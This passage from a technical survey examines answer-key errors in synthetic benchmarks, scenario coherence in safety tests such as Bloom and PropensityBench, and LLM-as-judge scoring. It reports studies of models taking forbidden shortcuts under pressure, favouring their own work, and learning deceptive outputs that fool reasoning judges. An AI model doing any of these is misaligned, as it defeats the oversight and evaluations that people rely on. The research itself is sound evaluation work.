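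After three rounds of training with this verifier, the solver's accuracy on the hardest of three integration benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. Lai and colleagues compared the system with R-Zero, which takes its answer keys from a majority vote. R-Zero reached 31.9% after one round and fell to 30.5% after three. The systems also differ in how the setter is initially trained, so the source of the keys may not explain the whole gap.

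### When models agree against the key

If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the models share an error or the key is wrong. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used such disagreement as a cue for human review. They ran 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. If no model, or only one, answered an item correctly, they checked it against the original exam materials. They found and corrected two wrong keys. The other flagged items were difficult, depended on an image, or needed results from an earlier question that the models had not seen. An automatic filter would have deleted all the flagged items, regardless of the cause.

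The share of such flags that turn out to be real errors varies enormously:

- In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, eight or more of twelve models agreed on the same non-key answer to 94 questions. An audit faulted the key in 59 of these cases, or 63%.
- In *Physics* (2025), two Qwen models gave the same answer against the key 168 times. Independent derivations of 157 of these answers led to eight proposed corrections, and a second check confirmed six, or 4%.
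- In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), four speech-recognition models unanimously contradicted the reference transcripts at 1,113 points. In the part of the data that people had annotated, 93% of such corrections also appeared in the human annotations.

The differences make sense. The two Qwen models are closely related, and they checked physics keys that had already been audited, so few errors remained. The speech models came from different developers and worked on a dataset known for its bad transcripts. A transcript also has so many possible errors that four models are unlikely to produce the same correction by chance, whereas two models that miss a four-option question will often choose the same wrong option.

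The medical figure needs some caution because the auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5. The study hid the tested models' answers and the reason for including each question from the auditor, and instructed a second reviewer to defend the published key. But if many models make the same medical error, the auditor may make it too. In 45 of the 59 cases, the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer, which could mean that the models were right or that the reviewer made the same error. The study has released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

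*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that on 134 of the 1,500 items in MMStar, a test of image understanding, every usable model answer was the same option, which differed from the answer key. The audit sensibly treats these items as candidates for human review rather than correcting them automatically.

### Whether rankings survive bad keys

A developer might accept some wrong keys if the test still put the models in the right order. Yuan and colleagues' argument for this, as explained earlier, assumes that the models being compared match the faulty keys equally often, so that a share K of faulty items shrinks the gap between them but keeps its sign. To judge whether an observed gap could be chance, they compute

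z = (ā − b̄)√N / √[ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄)]

where ā and b̄ are the observed accuracies and N is the number of items. K doesn't appear in the formula, and they conclude that unbiased errors do not affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

That conclusion holds only for a given observed gap. The observed gap is already the true gap multiplied by 1 − K, so for a given true gap, z falls as errors increase. Compensating for this takes roughly 1/(1 − K)² times as many items, which is 17% more if K is 7.5% and 56% more if K is 20%. The paper's final formula also seems to contain a slip. It gives the probability that the higher-scoring model is truly better as 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but this is below one half whenever z is positive, so Φ(z) would make more sense.

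The medical audit supports the argument in a favourable case. Removing the 125 questions whose answer keys the audit faulted raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and did not change the ranking of the twelve models, except to separate two that had been tied. The tested models had not written those keys, so there was no obvious reason for the errors to favour any one model.

Models can score higher on tests whose answer keys they wrote. In *Silencer*, a follow-up by the team behind BenchMaker, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate tests with BenchMaker and then take one another's tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. On average, this relative score was higher on a model's own test than on a human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.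 If the reference group averaged 60%, an advantage of 0.103 would be about six percentage points, enough to reverse the order of closely matched models.

The team then changed one factor at a time to find the cause. Replacing the keys of human-written questions with a model's own answers gave that model an advantage of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language. Rewording human questions in the model's style gave it only 0.021 and 0.006, and letting it choose the questions gave it 0.025 and 0.008. Wrong keys therefore accounted for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language. This contradicts the assumption that the compared models match faulty keys equally often, at least when one of them wrote the test.

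BenchMaker's own results do not test this case. Twelve models' scores on its tests correlated at 0.935 with their scores on the human-written mathematics benchmark and at 0.967 with those on the language benchmark, but GPT-4o mini, which wrote the items, was not one of the twelve. The models also ranged from very small to much stronger ones, which even a test that is not very precise can separate.

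Using several generators reduces the problem. *Silencer* has each generator reconsider its keys after seeing the other models' answers and reasons. It then combines the generators' tests, giving more weight to those whose results are closer to the combined result. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Favouritism also has sources other than the keys. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that each model ranked itself first in translation when it both wrote the source texts and graded the translations. Writing the source texts was enough on its own to give a model an advantage.

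### Voting on the output of programs

An answer key can come from a vote even when it is produced by running code, which can look like an independent check. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming tasks to train models and needed test inputs with correct outputs for each task. They had models write several programs per task, ran every program on each input, and took the most common output as the expected one. They then scored the programs on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and selected the best. If a different program did best on the other half, they discarded the task.

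Running the programs shows exactly what each one prints, which avoids having to judge whether two answers match. It can't show that the programs solve the right problem, because the same models wrote them all from the same task description. If most of the programs are based on the same misreading of that description, the expected output will be wrong.

Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the voted outputs on 500 real competition tasks with known answers. Accuracy was 94.4% with four programs, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen, so quadrupling the votes removed only about an eighth of the errors. Mixing models helped more. In a separate comparison, four programs from DeepSeek-R1 gave 89.9% accuracy, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave 92.6%. Using four from each model added only 0.4 points.

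Even 95% accuracy per output may be too low for a test in which a program has to pass every case, because one wrong expected output fails every correct program. If errors were independent and each task had 20 cases, an error rate of 5.3% would leave about two-thirds of the tasks with at least one wrong expected output. Errors probably cluster in particular tasks, so the real share should be lower, but it would still be higher than the error rate per output suggests.

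Wu and colleagues checked 150 of the generated tasks by hand. They judged 90.0% to be well defined and found that the voted outputs were wrong in 12.7%. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying what the program should read and print. The expected output in these tests was empty, presumably because the programs all defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs agreed.

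Wu and colleagues added a one-line rule that rejects empty expected outputs. This catches the error, whereas more votes would only have confirmed the empty output. If the rule removes all the empty outputs and nothing else changes, the error rate falls from 12.7% to about 0.8%, though a sample of 150 is too small to measure such a low rate precisely.

They also discarded about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, passed none of the voted tests. They argue that a task on which such a capable model fails completely is probably ambiguous or incomplete. It could also be a sound task with wrong expected outputs, or just very hard. Discarding so many tasks is acceptable in training, but in a test it would cap the difficulty near the level of the filtering model.

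### Checks from outside the samples

A better check derives the answer by a method that the model's tendencies can't influence. One of BenchMaker's published items asks in how many ways three proteins can be distributed over four locations in a cell, if every location must contain at least one protein and overlaps are allowed. A short program can list all 4,096 combinations of presence and absence and count those with no empty location. The count is 2,401, which matches the answer key. The options also include 4,096, which is the result of forgetting that no location can be empty, and a majority vote could easily select it.

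A program of this kind is reliable only if it translates the question correctly. If a model writes the check for the jacket item and again assumes that equal percentage changes cancel, the program will return €80. Listing all the cases or substituting the answer back into the question is safer than repeating the original derivation in code, because these checks use different steps.

Simple mechanical rules are worth running first. Rastogi and colleagues discarded questions that had embedded images or formulas that would not compile, along with questions that a model classified as incomplete or off-topic. This removed about 24% of their raw collection before any comparison with the keys. A similar rule might have caught another of BenchMaker's published items, a text-only question about an apartment building that refers to "the accompanying diagram".

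Factual questions need a source. In *WIST* (2026), a model writes questions and keys from a web document, then answers the questions without the document. The key therefore has support that the later answers lack, and a mismatch may only mean that the model doesn't know the fact. The document can show which answer is right if it is correct and the model has read it properly. The Icelandic question about Sigurjón Nordal's parents shows that a model can be given an article and still write a key that the article doesn't support.

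Some items can't be checked by computation or against a single authoritative source. Another BenchMaker example describes a woman with diabetes who changes her diet, starts walking, and takes a new medication and a herbal supplement. The question asks for the most likely cause of her symptoms. The key is the medication, but several of the ten options are plausible. An expert needs to review such an item and may conclude that it has no single best answer.

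Experts also disagree about whether a benchmark or a model is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics doctoral students reviewed questions on which a grader had marked a model wrong, and decided whether the fault lay with the benchmark, the grader or the model. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). In 19 of those cases, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model, which is the judgment an answer-key audit has to make. A third reviewer settled all the disagreements.

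Because expert time is scarce, the samples are most useful for deciding which items experts should review. According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, but disagreement is a strong reason to look more closely. Reviewers can start with items where the vote contradicts the key, and keep the hard but sound ones that an automatic filter would have deleted. They also need to check a random sample of the items that passed, because errors shared by the vote and the key can only be found there. If they check 100 of these items and find no wrong keys, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

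## Coherence in generated scenarios and dialogues

Software can catch some wrong answer keys by comparing them with other answers to the same question, but a scenario often has no answer key. A model may also write the roles, rules and tools before the conversation and many of the messages during it. Chain of thought can still help the model plan parts that fit together. Repeated sampling helps much less, so developers mostly split the work into stages and check the result of each.

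### Why long content is harder to check

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model respects a limit on its authority. The model plays a clerk at a shop's refund desk, where refunds over €100 need a supervisor's approval and no refund is possible after 30 days. On 20 May, a customer asks for a refund on a €140 coffee machine and mentions buying it on 3 May. Nine turns later, the order system shows the purchase date as 3 March. If the model now refuses, it may be applying the 30-day limit, so the tester can't tell from the refusal whether it respects the approval rule.

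Voting would not catch this mistake, because twenty samples would describe twenty different shops, and methods for voting on free text only work when the samples have comparable parts to count. Picking the most common version of each part could even introduce contradictions, as with the two incompatible repairs to the jacket question.

The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with length. A scenario with n facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts, which is 45 pairs for ten facts and 780 for forty. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but a checker has to work out which are related. Longer conversations also give the model more chances to contradict itself. If each turn has a 2% chance of contradicting something earlier, about 45% of 30-turn conversations will contain a contradiction (1 − 0.98³⁰). Comparing each message only with the one before it would miss the conflict between the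 two purchase dates.

### What has to agree

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed checklist for this problem. The benchmark tests how well AI agents work with people on 397 tasks, in fields such as retail and air travel. The table applies a similar check to the refund desk.

| Part | What it must agree with | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Each participant's duties and permissions | The clerk has to approve the refund, but only the supervisor can use the approval tool |
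| Known and unknown facts | Each other | The customer supposedly doesn't know the order number, but quotes it |
| Tools | The facts and the task | The refund tool needs a return number that no other tool supplies |
| Rules | The task and the correct outcome | The rules allow 30 days, but the scoring assumes 14 |
| Messages | The facts and earlier messages | The supervisor's deadline moves from tonight to next week |
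| Label for the tested behaviour | What the scenario lets the model do | The label is "exceeds its authority", but the refund is only €40 |

Wu and colleagues' own examples include an email address listed as both known and unknown, and a customer who wants an exchange when the scoring criteria require only a return. Software can find some of these defects. HAS-BENCH loads each scenario into the program that will run the test, which exposes missing fields, undefined participants and nonexistent tools. A panel of models then looks for contradictions in meaning.

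Some contradictions are deliberate. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the model handles building permits. A summary states that all inspections passed, but the original records show that the fire-safety inspection has to be repeated. The scenario tests whether the model notices this and holds the permit back, which would be impossible if a checker had removed every contradiction. The designer therefore needs a separate record of what is true in the scenario and which documents contain intentional errors.

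### Bloom's shared written analysis

Bloom is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering users, and Bloom generates scenarios to measure how often a model shows it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any sample conversations. It writes an analysis of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
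2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, standing instructions for the tested model, and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model writes the opening messages and then plays both the user and the tools. It stops when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and rates other qualities, such as realism. Another judge then summarises the whole set.

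The later stages receive the first stage's analysis, which is meant to keep them on track and stop the models from refusing to write about misbehaviour. For the refund desk, the analysis might specify that a clerk exceeds its authority only if it knows the approval rule and pays without approval. The ideation model would then include the rule in the clerk's instructions, the rollout model would avoid having the supervisor approve the refund in passing, and the judge would look for payment without approval.

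Writing the analysis first is much like writing a rationale before the answer key, and it has the same weakness. If the analysis wrongly treats a request for approval as a violation, the scenarios and scores may all repeat that error and still agree with one another. Gupta and colleagues didn't test generation without the analysis, so their experiments don't show how much it contributes to coherence.

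The rollout stage is especially prone to contradictions because the model invents the tools' replies as it goes. If the scenario doesn't specify a purchase date, the model has to make one up when the clerk looks for it, and then keep to it. A good plan can also fail in the rollout. In one test, several rollout models ran the same scenarios on an ordinary model and on a version instructed to become more and more upbeat. The two versions' scores differed by about six points with most rollout models, but by only one with GPT-5.

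### What reasoning changed at the ideation stage

Gupta and colleagues also examined what shapes the scenarios at the ideation stage. As a baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 used a medium amount of reasoning to write 100 single-turn scenarios for measuring political bias. They changed one setting at a time and ran each version three times. Another model classified the questions by topic, type, political slant, realism and suitability for the test.

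The questions varied widely by model. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Opus and Grok mostly wrote opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly wrote policy questions. When the model could search the web for party platforms, nearly all its questions were neutral and about policy.

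Gupta and colleagues conclude that the amount of reasoning did not meaningfully change the distribution of scenarios. However, they report in an appendix that the questions were spread almost evenly across the political spectrum when reasoning was off, which is a noticeable change for a test of political bias. The range of topics stayed about the same, so their conclusion is better supported for topics than for political slant.

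Neither result provides much evidence about coherence. Two sets of scenarios can have the same mix of topics and slants but very different numbers of contradictions, and single-turn scenarios contain few facts that could conflict. The ratings of realism and suitability, which come closest to measuring coherence, varied little between versions, but they came from a model with a short prompt. Switching off reasoning at the ideation stage also left the analysis from the first stage in place, so the model still had written reasoning to work from. The experiment gives good reason to use several models when a test needs varied scenarios, but it leaves open whether more reasoning makes long scenarios more consistent.

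Reasoning had a clearer effect when Gupta and colleagues varied it for the evaluator as a whole. They ranked Claude models by how much each favoured its own work, then used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, to measure how well the rankings agreed across settings. W was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning. The ranking covered few models. The evaluator also writes, runs and judges the scenarios, so the effect could come from any of these stages.

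### PropensityBench's five stages

A more controlled approach is to settle the facts before the conversation starts. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, test whether a model under pressure will take a forbidden shortcut when the approved method keeps failing. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the scenarios from a short specification of the field, workplace, role and forbidden kind of action. Applied to the refund desk, the five stages would produce:

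1. **States.** A refund request is waiting. In the approved ending, the clerk pays it after the required checks, and in the forbidden ending, the clerk pays it without them.
2. **Facts and tools.** The clerk knows at least five facts at the start and can discover at least five others with look-up tools. An approved tool pays the refund properly, and a forbidden one skips the checks.
3. **Rules.** These set out the clerk's duties and the harm that would follow from using the forbidden tool.
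4. **Task message.** This asks the clerk to deal with the refund.
5. **Pressure messages.** There are twelve for each of six kinds of pressure, such as time or money.

After each stage, hand-written software tests check the structure, and a judge model assesses quality, coherence and realism. If either check fails, the writer model redoes that stage. As with BenchMaker's stepwise checks, this can catch a bad fact before the model writes 72 pressure messages that depend on it. Even so, a 3% chance of a hidden contradiction at each stage would affect about 14% of finished scenarios. The writer and judge models also come from the same two model families, so they may miss the same problems.

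The pressure messages have to escalate steadily, which a model could easily get wrong over twelve messages. Sehwag and colleagues therefore hand-wrote the levels of pressure, such as how close the deadline is, and a schedule for using them. Each new message has a higher level of pressure, a more senior sender, or both. The model only has to put the specified level into words, although it could still write a date that conflicts with the previous message.

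Every look-up tool must take its inputs and outputs from a fixed list of facts, so two tools cannot return different purchase dates. In Bloom, by contrast, the rollout model has to stay consistent with details it generated earlier.

### Proving that the clerk can do the job

A fixed list also lets software prove that the clerk can find everything the approved tool needs. Sehwag and colleagues represent the facts as nodes in a graph and the look-up tools as edges that lead from known facts to new ones. Suppose the clerk starts with only the customer's email address and the name of the item, and has these tools (simplified from what PropensityBench would require):

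| Tool | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Find order | Email address | Order number |
| View order | Order number | Purchase date, price, payment reference |
| Find return | Order number | Return number |
| View inspection | Return number | Condition of the item |
| Pay refund (approved) | Price, payment reference, condition | – |

The search starts with the known facts and adds whatever the usable tools return. "Find order" gives the order number. "View order" and "Find return" can then give the price, payment reference and return number, and "View inspection" gives the condition. The clerk then has all three facts needed to pay the refund, so the scenario passes.

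In symbols, let K₀ be the facts known at the start. Each round adds the outputs of every look-up tool g whose inputs are all known:

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ ∪ {outputs of g : inputs of g ⊆ Kₜ}

The search stops when a round adds nothing new. The scenario is solvable if the final set contains every input of the approved tool. A tool that needs two facts can run only when both are known, so a path from just one of them isn't enough.

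Now suppose "Find order" needs the return number instead of the email address. The clerk then needs each number to find the other, so no tool can run and the search stops at once. The change looks harmless because many shops can find an order from a return slip. A human or a judge model reading the tools one at a time could easily miss this circular dependency, but the search always finds it.

The search does not check what the facts mean. A scenario still passes if the order system gives the date as 3 March and the customer's message gives it as 3 May. It also passes if the purchase is too old for any refund, so using the approved tool would break the rules. The judge model and human reviewers have to catch these problems.

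The proof that a task is "solvable" guarantees only that the model can make a correct call to the approved tool, not that the call will complete the task. During the test, that tool returns an error every time, because Sehwag and colleagues want to see whether the model persists, gives up or takes the shortcut.

### What human audits found

Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers assess the finished scenarios and removed those flagged as incoherent. The reviewers answered ten questions, such as whether the role could exist in the workplace and whether the approved tool was a proper way to do the task. These questions are good for finding parts that don't belong together, but none of them covers the pressure messages or whether specific dates and amounts match.

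In Jia and colleagues' ForesightSafety-SAGE, people wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, and GPT-5.4 used them to write 100 more per type. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the new scenarios, and after rule-based checks, 60 of each 100 remained. Two annotators then rated 160 of these machine-written scenarios from 1 to 5 on whether the risk label was correct, the scenario was realistic, and the tools were well designed. An annotator's judgment of a scenario passed if all three ratings were at least 3, and 307 of the 320 judgments (95.9%) passed. The most common defects were unclear roles or tasks and risk labels that did not fit the scenario. Less often, the tools did not suit the task, or the pressure or consequences were implausible.

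The pass rate is encouraging, but the audit was too light to establish how many scenarios were coherent. Each annotator spent two hours on 160 scenarios, an average of 45 seconds each, which left little time to compare distant details. The realism rating combined plausibility with coherence, so there is no separate figure for contradictions. The sample was also not random, because Jia and colleagues took ten scenarios of each type in the order they came out of the filter. If that order reflected the filter's scores, the annotators saw the best ones.

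The two annotators reached the same pass-or-fail verdict on 147 scenarios and disagreed on 13. Because they gave only 13 failing judgments in total, they never failed the same scenario. Their agreement rate was 91.9%, about the same as the 92% expected if each had failed 4% of scenarios at random. The audit therefore gives little indication of which scenarios were defective.

HAS-BENCH used more reviewers per scenario and had them rate coherence and realism separately. Three people rated each of 79 scenarios, and 72 (91.1%) passed. All three gave the same rating 78% of the time. At least two agreed 97% of the time, but this is a weak test because random ratings on a three-point scale would produce a majority 78% of the time. The 91.1% and 95.9% pass rates aren't comparable, because the benchmarks used different criteria.

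These audits examined scenarios before any conversation took place. When a model improvises the user's messages, as in Bloom and ForesightSafety-SAGE, new contradictions can arise later, so reviewers would also need to read a sample of finished conversations.

### Coherence, realism and the intended behaviour

A coherent scenario can be very unrealistic. If the refund desk's rules require the chief executive to approve every refund over €1, and all the messages and tools follow that rule, nothing in the scenario contradicts anything else. The shop with two purchase dates is incoherent but seems quite realistic, since real records contain mistakes.

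A scenario can be coherent and realistic but still not test the intended behaviour. With a €40 refund, the clerk never needs approval, so it has no opportunity to exceed its authority. Wu and colleagues handle this with a second panel of models, which reviews scenarios only after they pass the coherence checks. HAS-BENCH is about working with people, so the panel rejects any scenario that an agent could complete in exactly the same way without human help.

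Bloom's judge also rates how unrealistic and how invalid each conversation is. In one set of 150 conversations, the tested model showed less self-preference when these ratings were higher or when it seemed aware of being tested. Removing the worst conversations slightly raised the measured rate, so poor scenarios may have hidden some of the behaviour. But removing conversations in which the model seemed aware of the test also removes cases where it may have behaved well because of that awareness, so the higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate.

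Gupta and colleagues tested more directly whether Bloom measures the intended behaviour. They instructed Claude models to show ten different quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect pronounced behaviours, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones, because the instructions used the same description of the quirk that Bloom used to write the scenarios. It also provides little evidence about coherence, since a model instructed to flatter will do so even if the dates in the scenario are inconsistent.

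A possible inconsistency in a scenario can affect what a result means. In PropensityBench, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the explicit warnings were the same. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the model relies on superficial cues instead of considering consequences. That is plausible, but a harmless name beside a severe warning also gives the model conflicting signals about the tool. A version with a neutral name, such as "Tool B", would help separate the two explanations.

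## Reasoning and repeated sampling in machine labels and scores

After a scenario has run, a judge usually has to decide what the tested model did. Judges also rate generated items and scenarios, and many of the validity figures in the earlier sections came from them. Developers often have judges reason before they score, or score the same text several times. Taking a vote among repeated scores ignores how close the scores are. A 4 and a 5 are almost the same verdict, but a vote treats them as simply different answers, like €75 and €80 in an arithmetic problem.

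### From rubric to score

A judge's prompt normally contains the text to be scored and a rubric that lists the criteria and explains each score. For the refund desk, the rubric might assign 1 if the clerk gets approval before paying more than €100, and 10 if it knows the rule and pays without approval. The judge compares the transcript with the rubric, writes an analysis, and then prints a score. The order matters, as it does with a rationale and an answer key, because an analysis written after the score can only justify it.

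G-Eval, from 2023, is an early example. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it gives the model criteria and a list of evaluation steps, and its developers reported that its scores for summaries correlated better with human ratings. G-Eval computes its score from the probabilities of the possible score tokens instead of relying only on the printed number, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

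A judge can score one text at a time (pointwise scoring), score two texts in the same prompt (pairwise scoring), or name the better of two without scoring them (pairwise ranking). These formats can produce conflicting verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges often give one answer the higher score but prefer the other in a direct comparison.

Whatever the format, it matters whether a judge agrees with itself, with other models or with people. A judge might give a refund transcript an 8 five times in a row, and another model might also give it an 8, but a person who knows the shop's rules might still give it a 3.

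### The mean and the most common score

Just before a judge prints a score, it has a probability for each possible score. This is its judgment distribution. Sampling at temperature 0 returns the most probable score, called the mode, and a vote over many samples tends towards the same result. The alternative is the mean, which weights each score s by its probability:

mean = Σₛ s × P(s)

Suppose a judge rates two texts from 1 to 5.

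| Text | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.2 |

A and B tie because their most common scores are the same, although the judge clearly rates A higher. If the judge drew one score for each text, A would win 64% of the time, tie 36%, and never lose. Taking more votes would only make the tie between the most common scores more likely.

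*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both methods on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set.

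Most of the mean's advantage over the mode seems to come from breaking ties. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs when it scored each response separately without chain of thought. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, where a tie would have counted as 50%. Breaking ties therefore accounts for 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point improvement from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points. A finer scale did not prevent ties, since GPT-4o's modes still tied on 20% of pairs when it could give any score from 1 to 99.

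Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually gave better results than using the single most likely score, although the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets. If a vendor doesn't reveal token probabilities, the user can sample several scores and average them, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) does with eight samples per response.

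### How one chain of thought narrows the scores

Scoring with the mean was more accurate without chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. This is surprising, given how much reasoning helps models answer questions. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that writing an analysis commits the judge to one view of the text and removes most of the judge's uncertainty.

Suppose text B has a flaw that comes up in 40% of the analyses the judge might write. Before it writes one, it gives 40% probability to a score of 2 and 60% to a score of 4. If it then writes an analysis that leaves out the flaw, nearly all the probability moves to 4, and the mean score no longer reflects the earlier uncertainty.

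With r for the analysis, the variance of the score s has two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after an analysis, and the second is the variation between analyses. For text B, the total variance is 0.96. If every analysis fully determines the score, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.96. A single analysis can't show this variation, but averaging the scores from several can recover the mean of 3.2. In each of the 40 comparisons, the judge wrote only one explanation, at temperature 0, so the result is evidence against relying on a single chain of thought but doesn't show that an average over several would do worse.

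The measured distributions did narrow. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without chain of thought and 0.039 with it. But the effect on accuracy was very uneven:

| Judge | Accuracy with chain of thought | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% |
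| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% |

These are pointwise results on RewardBench using the mean. Nearly all of the 6.5-point average gain comes from the three small judges, which may also have reasoned badly. But bad reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because it should have hurt the mode about as much, and removing chain of thought improved the mode by only 1.4 points on average.

Pairwise ranking was different. On MT-Bench, another set of response pairs, Prometheus-2-7B chose correctly 75.4% of the time with chain of thought and only 33.4% without it, worse than chance. A small model probably can't compare two long texts within the computation for one token, so it needs to write the comparison out. Scoring both texts in one prompt largely avoided the problem, since the scores serve as an intermediate step. Prometheus reached 80.9% that way without chain of thought. GPT-4o,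 the strongest judge, ranked RewardBench pairs slightly better without chain of thought.

### Judges that are reasoning models

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only brief explanations. A more recent paper, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), compares small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The judges had to pick the better response in each RewardBench pair, and they saw every pair in both orders.

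Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. Combining several judgments without reasoning gave only 80.0% and used three times the compute of a single judgment, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for reasoning. Reasoning also made the verdict less dependent on the order of the responses, raising consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%.

Safety was an exception. A judge given a detailed rubric but no reasoning step scored 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without the rubric. The rubric specified what a proper refusal looks like and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning longer, so the test's designer has to supply it.

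These results come from pairwise ranking, the format in which small judges had already needed chain of thought, so they do not overturn the earlier finding. They do not show whether a current reasoning model gives better pointwise scores when it reasons, or whether averaging over several chains would restore the lost uncertainty.

Better accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't make a judge hard to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and used those judges to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges easily learned to exploit them. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the reference judge by writing deceptive outputs, which also fooled other judges on a popular benchmark.

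### Bloom's judge tests

To check the 1-to-10 scores from Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

With only 40 transcripts, the 95% range is roughly 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet, so their ranking is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage.

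A judge's scores can have a high rank correlation with human scores and still be too high or too low. Bloom's main measure is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. A judge that added two points to every human score of up to 8 could rank those transcripts perfectly, but it would count every 5 and 6 as a case of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately. Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, and the few large disagreements had no common cause. This supports relying on Opus more for pronounced behaviour than for borderline cases near the threshold.

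They also tested whether judges repeat their own scores. Each judge scored 50 transcripts five times, with small changes to the prompt to keep the system from reusing stored computations. The Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly in tests for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and varied even more without extended reasoning.

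Each repeated score came from a separate judgment, so the spread in scores reflects the total variation, including differences between chains of thought. A Claude judge's scores are steady enough that one is usually enough to estimate its typical score. GPT-5's scores vary more, so averaging several gives a better estimate. The experiment can't show which judge is more accurate.

### A steady judge can be wrong

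The average squared error of a judge's scores for one text can be divided into two parts:

average squared error = (average score − correct score)² + variance

Suppose a transcript deserves a 4. One judge always gives it a 7, so its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 9. Another gives 2, 4 and 6 equally often, so its variance and average squared error are both about 2.7. Averaging many scores gives the correct 4 for the second judge but still gives 7 for the first, and with that score Bloom would count the transcript as a case of the behaviour every time.

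A judge can give consistent scores because it barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. A judge that gives everything a 10 would pass any test of repeatability. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems a score close to 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use whose repeated verdicts matched very closely (a reliability above 0.95), even though the order of the responses strongly influenced those verdicts.

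Short-answer grading provides a direct measurement of how often a unanimous judge is wrong. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen2.5-72B label students' science answers ten times each and kept only labels with enough agreement. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95%, which with ten runs means all ten, had these effects:

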